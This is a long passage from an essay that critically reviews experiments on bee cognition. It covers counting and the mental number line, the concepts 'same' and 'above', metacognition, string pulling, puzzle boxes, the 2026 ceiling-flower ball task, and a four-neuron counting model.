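When the new cards had one shape each, the bees flew first to the left in 26 of 28 tests. When the cards had five, they flew first to the right in 22 of 28. Whether three counted as small depended on the training. Bees trained on one shape usually flew to the right when shown three, and bees trained on five usually flew to the left. The team repeated that comparison with an experimenter who didn't know how each bee had been trained, and the preferences were stronger, at 83 and 88 per cent. Bees shown the number they had trained on had no reliable side preference.

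The researchers also tested whether the bees were comparing the total length of the shapes' outlines with the length they remembered. They trained bees on three shapes whose outlines totalled 24 centimetres, then offered one rectangle with a 24-centimetre outline and another with a 12-centimetre outline. The bees tended to go left for either rectangle. In another experiment, the cards had two or five shapes but were matched for outline, area and density. Bees trained on three shapes still went left for two and right for five, each time in 16 of 21 first choices.

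Edge length and area don't easily explain these results. Spatial frequency is harder to rule out, because one rectangle makes a plainer picture than three separate shapes, whatever its outline. A bee that went left when a picture was plainer than the one it remembered, and right when it was busier, would pass some of these tests. Matching area and outline in the last experiment makes this explanation less likely, but doesn't measure spatial frequency directly.

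There is also some doubt about calling this a mental number line. In comments to Science News reported by IFLScience, the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez warned against reducing complex human ideas such as a number line to something this simple. He pointed out that the Yupno people of Papua New Guinea don't use a mental number line. The bees clearly linked displays with fewer items to the left, but that doesn't mean they picture numbers along a line.

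### What can a bee actually see?

The nine-neuron model assumes that spatial frequency rises with the number of shapes. In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) questioned whether this holds for bees. A honeybee's eye resolves only coarse patterns, and they argue that earlier calculations left out the low spatial frequencies that bees rely on. They recalculated the cards' properties with those frequencies included.

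ScienceAlert reports that the link between the number of shapes and visible detail then became much less consistent. That makes sense, because the coarsest part of a picture depends mostly on how much black there is and where it lies, and the cards had equal amounts of black. If cards with more shapes don't reliably look more detailed to a bee, the bee can't use detail to pick them out. Zanon and colleagues conclude that honeybees process number itself. Five of the eight, including Howard, ran the disputed experiments, so the analysis isn't independent, though that's no reason to reject the calculation.

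The recalculation is a good answer to the model, at least in the form that MaBouDi and colleagues built, but it doesn't by itself explain what their bees did. Nearly two-thirds of the time, those bees chose the opposite cards to the ones they should have preferred if they were using number. Spatial frequency was only one of three properties that conflicted with number, so bees that couldn't see the difference in spatial frequency could still have used edge length or convex hull. The 2026 paper, as quoted in Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math*, rejects the idea of bees "relying on spatial frequency alone", which leaves open the possibility that they rely on something else that isn't number.

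A bee also sees more detail as it flies closer, because the pattern takes up more of its view. A pattern too fine to see from the entrance of a maze may be clear from a few centimetres away. Any calculation of what a bee can see therefore depends on an assumed viewing distance, but bees often move around in front of a card before they land.

*A numerical bias in honeybees*, a preprint from March 2026, reports an experiment on what bees do when number conflicts with other properties. The researchers trained honeybees to tell two items from four. For some bees, number rose together with total area and outline, and for others it rose together with convex hull. As in the 2021 study, the bees could succeed in training by following either number or the properties that rose with it. When the researchers separated number from these properties, the bees relied mainly on number. Some ignored the other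 properties completely, while others switched between properties and favoured the non-numerical ones when these conflicted with number.

This is the most direct reply to the 2021 result, and the two are hard to reconcile. Differences in strategy between bees don't explain the disagreement well. If some of the 20 bees in 2021 had strongly favoured number, individual scores should have varied widely, but the standard deviation was about 8 percentage points around an average of 37, so nearly all the bees leaned the same way. The choice of numbers may be a better explanation. Four is twice two, whereas the 2021 conflict test used three against two, a smaller difference that a bee might easily overlook when edges and hull both favour the other choice. Another possible explanation is that those other properties changed together in 2021, while the later experiment separated outline from hull. One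 laboratory could test both explanations by using both sets of cards with the same bees.

The evidence so far that bees can respond to small numbers is fairly good. It comes from several kinds of task, and no single property, such as edge length, explains the results of all of them. The evidence is poor that bees always respond to number when shown cards with different numbers of shapes, because they could get much the same scores by following edges. The claims about zero and arithmetic depend heavily on such cards.

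MaBouDi and colleagues suggest testing whether bees can match numbers across senses, which would be much harder to do with a shortcut. After a mixed series of shapes and tones, monkeys can choose a picture with as many squares as there were shapes and tones combined. Shapes and tones have no edge length or hull in common, so number is about the only thing left to match. A bee that could match a number of flashes to the same number of puffs of scent would show something close to an idea of number, because its skill would not depend on what the items looked like.

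## Can bees learn abstract concepts such as "same" and "above"?

A concept is abstract here if it concerns a relation between things rather than how they look or smell. Two blue discs are the same as each other, and so are two lemon scents, although the two pairs have nothing else in common.

Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, separates rules such as "same" and "above" from ordinary categories. A bee that learns to choose any picture with slanting stripes may need only nerve cells that respond to slanting lines and a link between those cells and a sugar reward. It is harder to say what nerve cells that detect "same" would respond to. If bees can learn "same" with one kind of thing and apply it to another, they show a small degree of generality, which the face and number experiments did little to demonstrate.

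### Same and different

In 2001, researchers in Berlin and Canberra trained honeybees in a maze to choose the stimulus that matched a sample. One group trained on blue and yellow discs, and another on vertical and horizontal gratings. The sample changed from visit to visit and never had sugar on it.

Success in training would be little evidence that bees had learned the concept "same", because they are good at memorising pairs. *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* (Zhang, 2006) describes bees that learned to choose blue after smelling lemon and yellow after smelling mango, and chose correctly 77 to 79 per cent of the time. A bee could memorise "blue after blue" and "yellow after yellow" in the same way, and it would then not know what to choose after seeing a striped sample.

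Bees trained on colours chose the matching grating, and those trained on gratings chose the matching colour, with no sugar in the tests to teach them. Bees trained to match odours could also match colours. In that test, the sample and both options were colours, and only the matching rule came from the training with smells. Other bees learned to choose whichever option differed from the sample, and they too transferred their rule between colours and gratings.

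According to AI Impacts, the bees chose correctly 70 to 80 per cent of the time with new stimuli. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of comparative psychology, calls the transfer perfect and adds that nobody has shown that matching transfers between senses, even in non-human primates. "Perfect" presumably means that the bees did as well with new stimuli as with old ones, since they still got about one choice in four wrong. They also learned slowly. According to *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018), they needed 60 trials, while a bee can learn to associate a single colour or smell with sugar in three.

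Some critics attribute the result to flower constancy, the habit of staying with one kind of flower while it provides food. A bee that has just seen blue might therefore choose blue again. Giurfa, who led the 2001 study, replied that flower constancy depends on finding food at the flower, and the samples had none. Flower constancy also wouldn't lead a bee to choose the option that differs from the sample. This is a good reply, and I know of no version of the flower explanation that explains the "different" experiments.

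Familiarity is a better simple explanation. Many cells in the mushroom bodies respond up to 50 per cent less to something the bee has just encountered. A bee could therefore learn to approach or avoid whatever produces the weaker response, and this rule would work equally well for colours, stripes and smells. Cope and colleagues built a simulated bee brain that passes the 2001 tests this way.

The idea doesn't fit real bees perfectly. In recordings with odours, the weaker response lasts for minutes, but bees in matching experiments remember the sample for only about five seconds. The simplest version of the idea also has trouble explaining an experiment on order. Bees flew down a tunnel past two patterns, half a metre apart, and then chose between the same two patterns. Some found sugar at the pattern they had met first. Zhang reports that these bees chose it 73 per cent of the time, and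 about 65 per cent of the time when both patterns were new. The rule "choose what you have just seen" wouldn't help them decide, because they had just seen both. Familiarity could still explain the result if the more recent pattern seemed more familiar and the bees learned to choose the less familiar one.

Honeybees can also pick either the odd one out of three coloured discs or one of the matching pair, even when the colours are new. The task has no separate sample, but a bee that inspects the discs one at a time will still find the second member of the pair familiar. Giurfa points out that bees might also solve the task by number, by distinguishing one disc of a colour from two.

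AI Impacts describes an experiment in which ants apparently failed to learn "same" or "different". The ants smelled one odour and then chose between it and another in a Y-maze. Those trained on "same" stayed at chance throughout. Those trained on "different" reached 65 per cent correct, but the researchers concluded that neither group had learned the concept. A slight attraction to whichever odour was new could have helped the "different" group and held back the "same" group without either learning a rule. Ants have about a quarter as many neurons as honeybees, but one failure with one set of smells can't show that this was the reason.

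### Above and below

In 2011 Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and Giurfa trained honeybees on pictures of a shape above or below a reference mark, such as a horizontal line. Half the bees found sugar when the shape was above the mark and quinine when it was below. The other half had the opposite training. The shapes kept changing, and the final test used one that the bees had never seen. According to AI Impacts, the bees chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time.

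In that experiment the line stayed at the same height, so a bee could have ignored it and learned that sugar goes with a shape near the top of the picture. The researchers therefore varied the line's height from picture to picture in a second experiment. The bees still scored about 70 per cent, so the shape's height in the picture can't be the whole explanation.

A bee could use another shortcut that moving the line doesn't block. Suppose the reference mark is a cross, and sugar goes with any shape above it. The correct picture might be a disc over a cross, and the wrong one a cross over a disc. A bee can fly up to either picture and look only at the lower item. If it is the cross, she feeds there, and if it is anything else, she tries the other arm. She can do this without comparing the two positions, and it works just as well when the other shape is new to her, because she needs to recognise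 only the cross.

### What the cameras recorded

In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* (2018), Guiraud, Roper and Chittka repeated the experiment with a cross as the reference mark and filmed every trial at 120 frames a second. They replayed 46 hours of film at an eighth of normal speed and noted which part of each picture the bees inspected.

A pilot film of two bees had already shown that they could taste whether a feeder held sugar before landing, by brushing it with their antennae as they flew past. The contact was too brief for a person to notice. The team switched to feeders that a bee had to enter, and used fresh pictures on every trial to remove scent. In the 2011 study, stray tastes or smells might have raised the training scores, but not the scores in the final tests, which had no sugar and used fresh pictures.

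Every bee in the original study reportedly learned the task, but only 11 of 19 did in the repeat, and the standard was lenient. A bee had to be correct in at least 60 per cent of the last 20 trials, including at least 70 per cent in one of the two blocks of ten. A guessing bee would meet that standard about one time in five, so if all 19 had guessed, perhaps four would have passed. Far more than that passed, but some of the 11 may still have been guessing.

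The transfer result was weak too. Each of the 11 successful bees took the test with a new shape twice, and their first choices were correct in 14 of the 22 tests (64 per cent). The team found this just statistically significant by the usual threshold, though random choices would do at least as well about one time in seven. The bees' landings and touches over the whole test showed a smaller but more reliable preference, at 59 per cent.

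The film showed that after entering an arm, the bees went first to the lower item 64 per cent of the time, straight to the feeder 22 per cent, and to the upper item only 14 per cent. They usually went to a feeder next. Few bees seemed to compare the two items, and as a group the successful bees did not reliably choose the right arm from the decision chamber, where they could see both pictures. Guiraud and colleagues concluded that the bees had turned a problem about spatial relations into the simpler problem of recognising the lower item.

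That conclusion slightly overstates what the film shows. The bees that failed also inspected the lower item first, so the habit alone doesn't explain success. Unlike them, the successful bees sometimes left the wrong arm without trying its feeder. But they did so on only 19 per cent of their visits to a wrong arm, rising to 28 per cent in the last ten trials. A bee that checked the lower item and always acted on what it saw would have left every time. The shortcut is the best available explanation of what these bees learned, but they applied it inconsistently.

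One bee may have used a different method, comparing whole pictures from a distance. She chose the correct arm from the decision chamber in nine of her last ten trials, and had done better than average throughout. But if 19 bees picked arms at random, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one would get nine or more out of ten.

*Approach Direction Prior to Landing Explains Patterns of Colour Learning in Bees* supports the general point about viewing. It concludes that what bees learn about a target depends on how they see it as they fly in, and that researchers should rule out explanations based on viewing before proposing cognitive ones.

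The lower-item shortcut doesn't explain every experiment on spatial rules. Giurfa's 2025 review, which still lists "above" and "below" among the rules bees can learn, also describes a 2012 study that used pictures made of two images. The bees had to choose pictures whose images were different and correctly arranged, such as one above the other instead of side by side. They succeeded with new images. Because there was no constant cross to look for, checking one item would not have been enough. A bee could judge the arrangement by whether the whole picture was tall or wide, but it had to look at both images to tell whether they differed. When the researchers made the two rules conflict, the bees showed no preference, which suggests that they had learned both rules and gave them equal weight.

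### Avoiding the hard questions

In 2013, Perry and Barron used the above/below task to test whether bees can tell when they are likely to be wrong, a kind of self-monitoring that psychologists call metacognition. According to AI Impacts, the shape was well clear of the line on easy trials, overlapped it on hard trials, and was exactly half above and half below it on impossible trials. A bee could leave without choosing and enter another chamber, where she had to choose between a new pair of pictures of random difficulty.

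The bees scored about 80 per cent on easy trials and 50 per cent on hard and impossible ones. They opted out of the difficult trials about 10 per cent more often than the easy ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, the bees may not have been judging their own uncertainty. Pictures with overlapping parts led to quinine about half the time, so the bees could have learned to avoid such pictures.

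Perry and Barron answered this objection by comparing accuracy on hard trials. Bees were right about 60 per cent of the time when they chose to stay, compared with 50 per cent when they couldn't leave. Staying should have improved their accuracy if they stayed when they felt surer, but not if they were avoiding a type of picture. However, bees reached the forced trials only by opting out, so the difference could also have come from tired or distracted bees that opted out often, did more than their share of forced trials and made more mistakes on them. The experiment is clever, but the effect is too small to establish that bees can tell when they are unsure.

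### Larger and smaller

The bumblebees mentioned earlier changed strategy about two-thirds of the way through their training on relative size, but they had not forgotten what they had learned. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020), in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, trained 18 bees on a wall of six discs. Three discs showed a shape in one size and three showed it in another. For ten bees, the larger shapes had sugar and the smaller ones quinine, and for the other eight it was the other way round. There were three sizes, so the medium size was correct on some visits and wrong on others.

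Each bee made 30 visits. Between the 11th and the 20th, 72 per cent of first choices were correct. The bees couldn't have achieved this by reacting to the outcome of an earlier choice on the same visit, because there wasn't one. Over the last ten visits, accuracy on first choices fell to 54 per cent, about chance, while accuracy on second choices rose to 73 per cent. The bees now seemed to try any disc, then stay with that size if it had sugar and change if it had quinine.

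The team then replaced the sugar and quinine with water, so the strategy "stay if you won, switch if you lost" no longer helped. The bees still chose the correct size more often than chance, including with a new shape and a new colour, so they had kept the size rule and could go back to it. Those that had made the best first choices before the switch also tended to do best in the test with familiar shapes.

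MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that the bees switched to save mental effort, since reacting to the last outcome needs only a brief memory. The bees did make fewer choices per visit, down from 7.1 to 5.1. But a bee that used the size rule for her first choice and reacted to outcomes afterwards would have done better and tasted less quinine. The switch shows flexibility, but it remains unclear why the bees gave up a useful rule.

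The bees may have learned a simpler rule than "choose the larger". For bees trained to choose larger shapes, the smallest size was always wrong and the largest always right, so a bee could learn that big shapes are good and small ones bad without comparing them. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the sizes overlap between shapes, so that the medium rectangle was bigger than the large cross. However, the small training shapes all covered about one square centimetre and the large ones at least four and a half, and the final tests always paired a small shape with a large one.

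A better test is to train a bee to choose medium over small, then offer it medium and large. It should choose large if it has learned "larger" and medium if it has learned "medium is good". Honeybees have applied a size rule to sizes outside their training range, according to MaBouDi and colleagues, who cite *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees* among the evidence. This makes it less likely that the bees only memorised absolute sizes, though a general preference for bigger things would also extend to new sizes.

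### Does a scanning habit count as a concept?

A bee that checks whether the lower item is a cross will choose correctly with any new shape above it, so by the usual standard she has a concept. Giurfa defends that standard, arguing that bees meet the criteria researchers apply to vertebrates: they choose by a relation, ignore what the objects look like and apply the same relation to new objects. Guiraud and colleagues think a bee can meet the standard without, strictly speaking, having a spatial concept.

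They also ask whether pigeons, baboons or even people given no instructions might solve the same task by looking at one item. If so, a transfer score too weak to establish a concept in a bee is also too weak in a baboon, and the standard would need to change for every species. The gap between bees and larger-brained animals might then be smaller, or less well measured, than it looks.

Bees may have a concept even if someone can explain how they solve the task, since every concept, including a person's, has some mechanism behind it. A concept differs from a habit in how much else the animal can do with it. The lower-item habit depends on a familiar cross and would fail if a new mark replaced it. A bee that understood "above" could cope with a new mark, and perhaps with three objects in a stack, where the middle one is above one neighbour and below the other.

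Bees have already passed a harder test of this kind with "same" than with "above", since they transferred "same" from smells to colours. Familiarity might explain even that, but a familiarity signal that works across the senses is useful for far more tasks than a habit of looking for a cross. To test whether bees have a fuller grasp of sameness, an experimenter could show a bee two identical discs as the sample, then let it choose between two identical gratings and two different ones. None of the gratings would resemble the discs, so the bee would have to match the relation itself.

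## Can bees use tools and solve problems they have not met before?

To get food that is out of reach, a bee has to change something first, whereas in a matching task it only has to pick one of the options in front of it. Psychologists have set animals problems like this for more than a century. In the best-known case, Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana above a group of chimpanzees, and after some failed grabs they stacked boxes and climbed up to it. This became the standard example of insight, which means solving a problem by understanding cause and effect, without trial and error, copying or earlier practice.

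An animal with insight can solve problems that neither evolution nor an experimenter has prepared it for, which is a large part of what general intelligence means. Researchers have used strings, boxes and balls to test bumblebees for insight.

### Pulling strings

In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), Alem, Perry and colleagues put blue artificial flowers under a low transparent table. Each flower held sugar water and had a string that stuck out past the table's edge. The bumblebees (*Bombus terrestris*) already knew that blue flowers contained sugar and could see them under the table, but they had to pull a string to get one.

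None of 291 bees pulled the string to get the sugar out from under the table in a first attempt lasting five minutes. They tried to reach the sugar from above, through the tabletop. The researchers gave 110 bees a second attempt, and two succeeded. Both were unusually exploratory and moved the string by accident while reaching under the table. They took about four minutes, compared with 22 seconds for practised bees. In three other colonies, some bees had more than ten attempts and never pulled a string.

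Training worked much better. The researchers started with half of each flower sticking out from under the table and moved it further under in four steps. The training took about five hours per bee, and 23 of 40 bees learned to pull the string. Watching a trained bee worked about as well. Of 25 bees that saw one pull strings ten times, 15 succeeded on their next attempt.

The bees that watched seem to have learned more about where to go than how to pull the string. When the string was where they had seen it, 92 per cent flew straight to that side of the table, but those that solved the task still took about three minutes. The researchers also showed 15 bees flowers that slid out on hidden threads, with no bee pulling, and none of them later solved the task.

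### How a moving flower can replace understanding

A bee could pull the flower out from under the table without knowing that the string is connected to it. Suppose she reaches under the table and her leg catches the string, moving the flower a little closer. She has learned to associate blue with sugar, so seeing the blue flower approach encourages her to repeat what she just did, and she keeps going until the flower comes out.

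Alem and colleagues tested this explanation by coiling a 14-centimetre string under the table, so that the first few tugs didn't move the flower. A bee that understood how the string worked should have kept pulling. None of the 27 bees tested solved this version, although they had watched the same kind of demonstration as the bees that did well with straight strings. Wolves and long-tailed macaques have solved coiled-string tasks. Some of the bees might have understood the task and given up because the string was so long, but that is unlikely to explain all 27 failures.

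With enough practice, bees depend less on seeing the flower move. Three of eight bees that had pulled strings more than 20 times also succeeded with the coiled string. In another test, the researchers replaced the blue flower with a colourless cap of sugar water. Only two of 15 newly trained bees got the sugar, but 11 of the 15 did after two more days of practice. By then they had probably learned to associate the string itself with food.

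A bee that understood how strings work should also avoid one that isn't connected to anything. In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings...*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) let bumblebees choose between a flower on a connected string and one on a string with a gap. Bees that had never pulled strings chose at random, with 10 of 21 picking the connected string first. After training with connected strings, 17 of 18 chose correctly, even though the broken string pointed straight at its flower.

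This apparent understanding disappeared when the researchers changed how the connected string looked. Eleven of 20 trained bees chose the connected string first when it was coiled and the broken one was straight, as did 10 of 19 when both were coiled. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bees had memorised the lollipop-like image of a flower on a straight string and looked for it in the test. The researchers also trained some bees in a way that hid the lollipop shape. Only ten of these bees pulled any string in the test, and over the whole test they chose broken strings more often than connected ones.

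Bees aren't far behind larger animals here. Dogs and cats also fail to choose the connected string without training, according to Wen and colleagues, and New Caledonian crows, known for using tools, showed no preference for it when they couldn't see the food approaching. These results therefore count against easy claims of insight in birds as much as in bees.

### What bees learn from one another

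In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to move a ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, the researchers trained some bees as demonstrators, using three balls but fixing the nearer two in place, so these bees always moved the furthest one. Untrained bees watched a demonstrator three times. When they were later alone on the platform, they moved the closest ball instead, and in another test they used a ball of a different colour.

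The observers improved on what they saw, since a shorter route takes less work, so they weren't copying exactly. But a bee could do this without comparing distances or noticing that the demonstrator was inefficient. If she had learned that a ball in the centre brings sugar, she could use the first ball she came to, which would usually be the closest.

Puzzle boxes better show the limits of a bee's own trial and error. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, built a box that bees could open in two ways. Bees that learned from a trained demonstrator used its method and mostly kept using it even after discovering the other one. Some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also opened the box, but less skilfully.

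In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), the group tested bees on a box that took two steps to open, with no reward for the first. The idea came from a box for cockatoos that had five locks and gave a reward only when the last was opened. No untrained bumblebee opened the two-step box without a demonstrator to learn from, and the researchers could train the demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward at the first step. About a third of the untrained bees that foraged with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever getting that extra reward.

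The feedback explanation would predict this. An accidental tug on a string brings the flower closer, but an accidental first step on the box changes nothing that a bee cares about, so she has no reason to repeat it. Bees can partly make up for this by learning from each other. In the string-pulling study, Alem and colleagues put one trained bee in each of three colonies, and after 150 sessions with pairs of bees, 54 of 104 foragers could pull strings. In one colony the skill kept spreading after the trained bee died. A colony can therefore keep a skill that very few of its members would discover alone, but that isn't evidence that its members are good at solving new problems.

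### A flower on the ceiling

The June 2026 study by Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues is the strongest evidence so far that a bee can solve a new problem by itself. It adapts Köhler's experiment for bees. Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, describes a round chamber about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, in which a bumblebee could walk but couldn't fly or reach the ceiling from the floor. The researchers put a blue ring, the "flower", on the ceiling above one of four pits. To reach it, a bee had to roll a foam ball into that pit and climb onto it. Each bee had one trial of up to 15 minutes.

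The researchers prepared three groups of bees differently.

| Group | Had found sugar at the blue flower | Had met the ball | Had moved the ball to get sugar | Solved the ceiling task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 75% |
| Restricted information | Yes | No | No | None, or far fewer |
| Control | No | No | No | None, or far fewer |

Prisco reports that bees in the last two groups could not solve the puzzle, while *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) reports that they solved it at a much lower rate. The two groups did about equally badly, so knowing about the flower was little help to a bee that didn't know about the ball.

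Loukola told Courthouse News, for *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving*, that he had expected 15 to 20 per cent of the prepared bees to succeed. The actual rate of 75 per cent is surprising compared with the string-pulling result, where two bees out of 110 succeeded. Moving the ball, like the first step of the puzzle box, brings no reward by itself.

### Had the bees learned to push the ball?

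Bhambore says in the University of Oulu's press release that "the bees had never been trained to roll the ball". According to the release, they had learned only that the flower contained sugar and that the ball was harmless and movable.

The team's own account of its data, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), shows that besides experience with the flower and the ball, the preparation included "a combined interaction where bees displaced the ball to access reward". In this step, according to Prisco, the researchers put the ball on top of the blue flower while the flower was still on the floor, and the bees pushed the ball off to get at the sugar.

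So the successful bees had learned that moving the ball could lead to sugar. Bhambore's statement is wrong if he meant that they had no training in moving it. They had not learned to move it towards a flower, put it in a pit or climb onto it to reach something. The press release is correct in its narrower statement that nobody trained them to move the ball underneath the flower.

The extra step matters because no group of bees had all the training except that step. The full-information group differed from the restricted group in three ways: it was used to the ball, knew that the ball moved and had earned sugar by moving it. Any of these could explain the difference in success. Loukola told Prisco that the bees needed to meet the ball beforehand to get over their fear of new objects. That justifies letting the bees explore the ball, but not rewarding them for moving it. A fourth group that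 knew the flower and had met a loose ball, but had never got sugar by moving it, would have shown whether the reward was necessary.

Nichola Raihani, who has written a book on animal intelligence, notes in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that bees without the pushing step never solved the problem. She infers that success probably depended on a learned association between moving the ball and getting food, and that bees can't reason their way to the answer without it. The string-pulling results support her. Those bees knew about the flower but had never got anything by moving a string, and all 291 failed at first.

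Her explanation accounts well for why the bees started pushing, but less well for where the ball went. Pushing a ball off a flower moves it away from the blue ring, so repeating that movement on the ceiling task would often take the ball in the wrong direction. Loukola similarly accepts that bees could learn to push the ball off the flower without understanding anything, but thinks the ceiling task required a goal and some grasp of the physics.

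A bee could get the ball to the right place without such a grasp in at least two ways. The first is luck. Bumblebees roll balls even when they get no food for it, the subject of the doctoral thesis *Do bumblebees play?*. The chamber was small, so a bee that kept rolling a ball for 15 minutes would have a fair chance of dropping it into the right one of four pits. Bees with no experience of the ball would be less likely to touch it, and so less likely to succeed by chance. In Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps*, Loukola acknowledged that chance and play could explain success in this first experiment.

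The second is a remembered image, like that of the lollipop in the string experiments. During preparation, the bees saw a ball next to a blue ring just before they got sugar. A bee that had learned to like that sight might keep pushing whenever the ball got closer to the blue, much as the string-pullers kept tugging when the flower got closer to them. Once the ball was under the flower, a bee stretching up towards the blue might climb onto the ball simply because it was there.

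### Hiding the flower

The researchers designed their other experiments to control for luck and visual feedback. In the first, they put a barrier with a small opening between the ball and the flower. A bee could walk through the opening and find the flower, but she couldn't see it from where the ball started. She had to fetch the ball through the opening and climb onto it under the flower. Sixteen of 22 bees (73 per cent) succeeded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*.

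A bee at the start could not see the flower, so she could not have been encouraged by seeing the ball get closer to it. Lars Chittka, who was not involved in the study, compared what the bees did to noticing a dead light bulb in one room and fetching a ladder from another. He told Prisco that this made their performance more impressive than that of Köhler's chimpanzees, who could see the banana the whole time.

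But a bee that got the ball near the opening, by luck or in play, might have seen the flower and steered by sight from there. The team therefore ran a harder version with three barriers, in which bees with a flower did not do significantly better than a comparison group. *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* calls the comparison bees untrained, but according to the data description they were bees tested with no flower in the arena. A trial counted as successful if the ball reached the last compartment, so a bee could succeed without a flower.

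This result is a problem for the paper's argument, because if bees move a ball through three barriers about as often when there is no flower, the flower isn't what makes them do it. The task may also have been so hard that few bees in either group managed it, in which case we can learn little from the comparison. Courthouse News describes some bees rolling the ball with no reward present as a sign that immediate rewards weren't driving them. That is true, but we would also expect bees to do this if they were playing.

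The last experiment gave the bees a choice of two places. Thirty bees first saw the flower above one of two compartments, at opposite sides of a rectangular arena. In the test, they could not see it from the ball's starting point and had to take the ball to the correct side. Twenty-three succeeded, or 77 per cent. (Michigan Public gives a figure of about 80 per cent for the tests with barriers, which is slightly higher than either count.)

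If each bee had guessed once between two sides, 23 or more would have been right less than once in 300 repeats of the experiment. Raihani has doubts about the training but finds this test and the barrier test hard to dismiss. She writes that the bees "overwhelmingly" took the ball to the side with the flower.

*Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* reports that 16 of the 23 successful bees did not move the ball to the wrong compartment first, so the other seven must have done so and then corrected themselves. Another seven bees failed, which the data description defines as putting the ball in the wrong compartment. On those definitions, 16 bees chose the correct side first and 14 chose the wrong side, about what coin tosses would produce. If bees chose a side at random, and half of those that chose wrongly then tried the other side, 75 per cent would succeed.

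That calculation may be too harsh, because some of the seven may only have started in the wrong direction and turned back before they reached the compartment. Turning back could also suggest that a bee cared where the ball ended up, although a playing bee would sometimes do it too. Still, the first choices are much weaker evidence of a plan than the 77 per cent figure suggests.

The bees were also free to inspect both compartments during the test, and the researchers recorded which one each bee checked last before moving the ball. A bee didn't have to remember the flower's position from training. She could look, walk back to the ball and remember the position just long enough to move the ball there. Even such a brief memory would count against the idea that she was only reacting to what she could see. The string-pulling experiments gave no sign of this kind of memory.

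### Is the ball a tool?

If the bees did take the ball to the flower deliberately, they may have known that standing on it would raise them. Or they may have learned that the ball and the flower's location both led to sugar, and so brought the two together. The experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations, because the ball was the only object available and the flower was always too high.

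An experimenter could put the flower within reach and leave the ball nearby. A bee that wanted the ball only as a step would ignore it, while one that had learned to bring balls to flowers might fetch it anyway. Bhambore has suggested a different test, offering bees both useful and useless objects to see whether they choose a useful one.

Loukola calls the ball a tool in the press release, but Prisco reports that the study itself does not call the behaviour tool use, because researchers disagree about what counts. Whether the bee would look for some other object if the ball weren't there matters more than the definition. Köhler's chimpanzees had poles and sticks as well as boxes, and a human who couldn't find a ladder would try a chair.

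On present evidence, the bees in the 2026 experiment seem to have combined things they had learned separately to deal with a situation they had never met. That is more flexible than pulling a string because the flower moves, and it comes closer than the other experiments to what general intelligence requires. But the bees needed a lot of preparation, including sugar rewards for moving the object they later used to solve the problem. A bee that can combine two lessons may still be stuck when one of them is missing, as the string-pullers were.

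A few bees also found a solution that nobody had intended. Bhambore told Kovac (2026), for *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, that these bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower. The team did not count this as success and left it out of the paper. Clinging to things is natural for a bee, so hanging there may not have taken much thought, but it was a sensible way to reach the flower.

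## How many neurons do these feats need?

A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, but researchers have built computer models that pass some of the same tests with far fewer. Each simplified neuron in these models adds up the signals that raise or lower its activity, then sends out its own signal. Some people conclude from the models' small size that the bees' feats are narrow tricks. Whether that follows depends on what the models do and what they leave out.

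### Counting with four neurons

Vasas and Chittka based their counting model on the way real bees inspect shapes up close. Skorupski and colleagues had published the flight path of a bee trained to choose cards with two shapes over cards with four. She flew over the shapes one at a time, a centimetre or two away. At that distance, the model's visual neuron covers a patch about 1.2 to 2.3 centimetres wide, so it receives input from one small part of the card at a time as the bee moves across it.

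The model has four neurons:

- The brightness neuron sends a pulse whenever the view gets lighter or darker, which happens at each edge of a shape.
- The brightness memory receives these pulses strongly, so any recent change takes it close to its maximum.
- The counting memory receives the same pulses weakly and adds each one to what it already holds.
- The evaluation neuron subtracts the counting memory from the brightness memory, so its activity falls as the bee passes more shapes.

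Both memories work by feeding their own output back to themselves, and both fade with time.

Suppose each pulse adds 0.03 to the counting memory, the brightness memory stays at 1, and nothing fades during the scan. These numbers are invented to keep the sums simple. Each shape produces two pulses, one when the bee reaches it and one when she leaves.

| Shapes passed | Pulses | Counting memory | Evaluation |
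|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A bee looking for two shapes leaves a card if the evaluation drops below about 0.8, the threshold Vasas and Chittka used. She finishes scanning a card with two shapes at 0.88 and lands, but on a card with four, the first edge of the fourth shape lowers the evaluation to 0.79 and she leaves. A bee trained to choose four would use the opposite rule.

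Given the real bee's flight path, the model landed on and left the same cards as the bee. Nobody had recorded flight paths in the 2018 experiment on zero, so Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal path over each shape. The model ranked the blank card lowest and, like the bees, did better when the two numbers were further apart. It also chose zero over two, which the real bees had failed to do.

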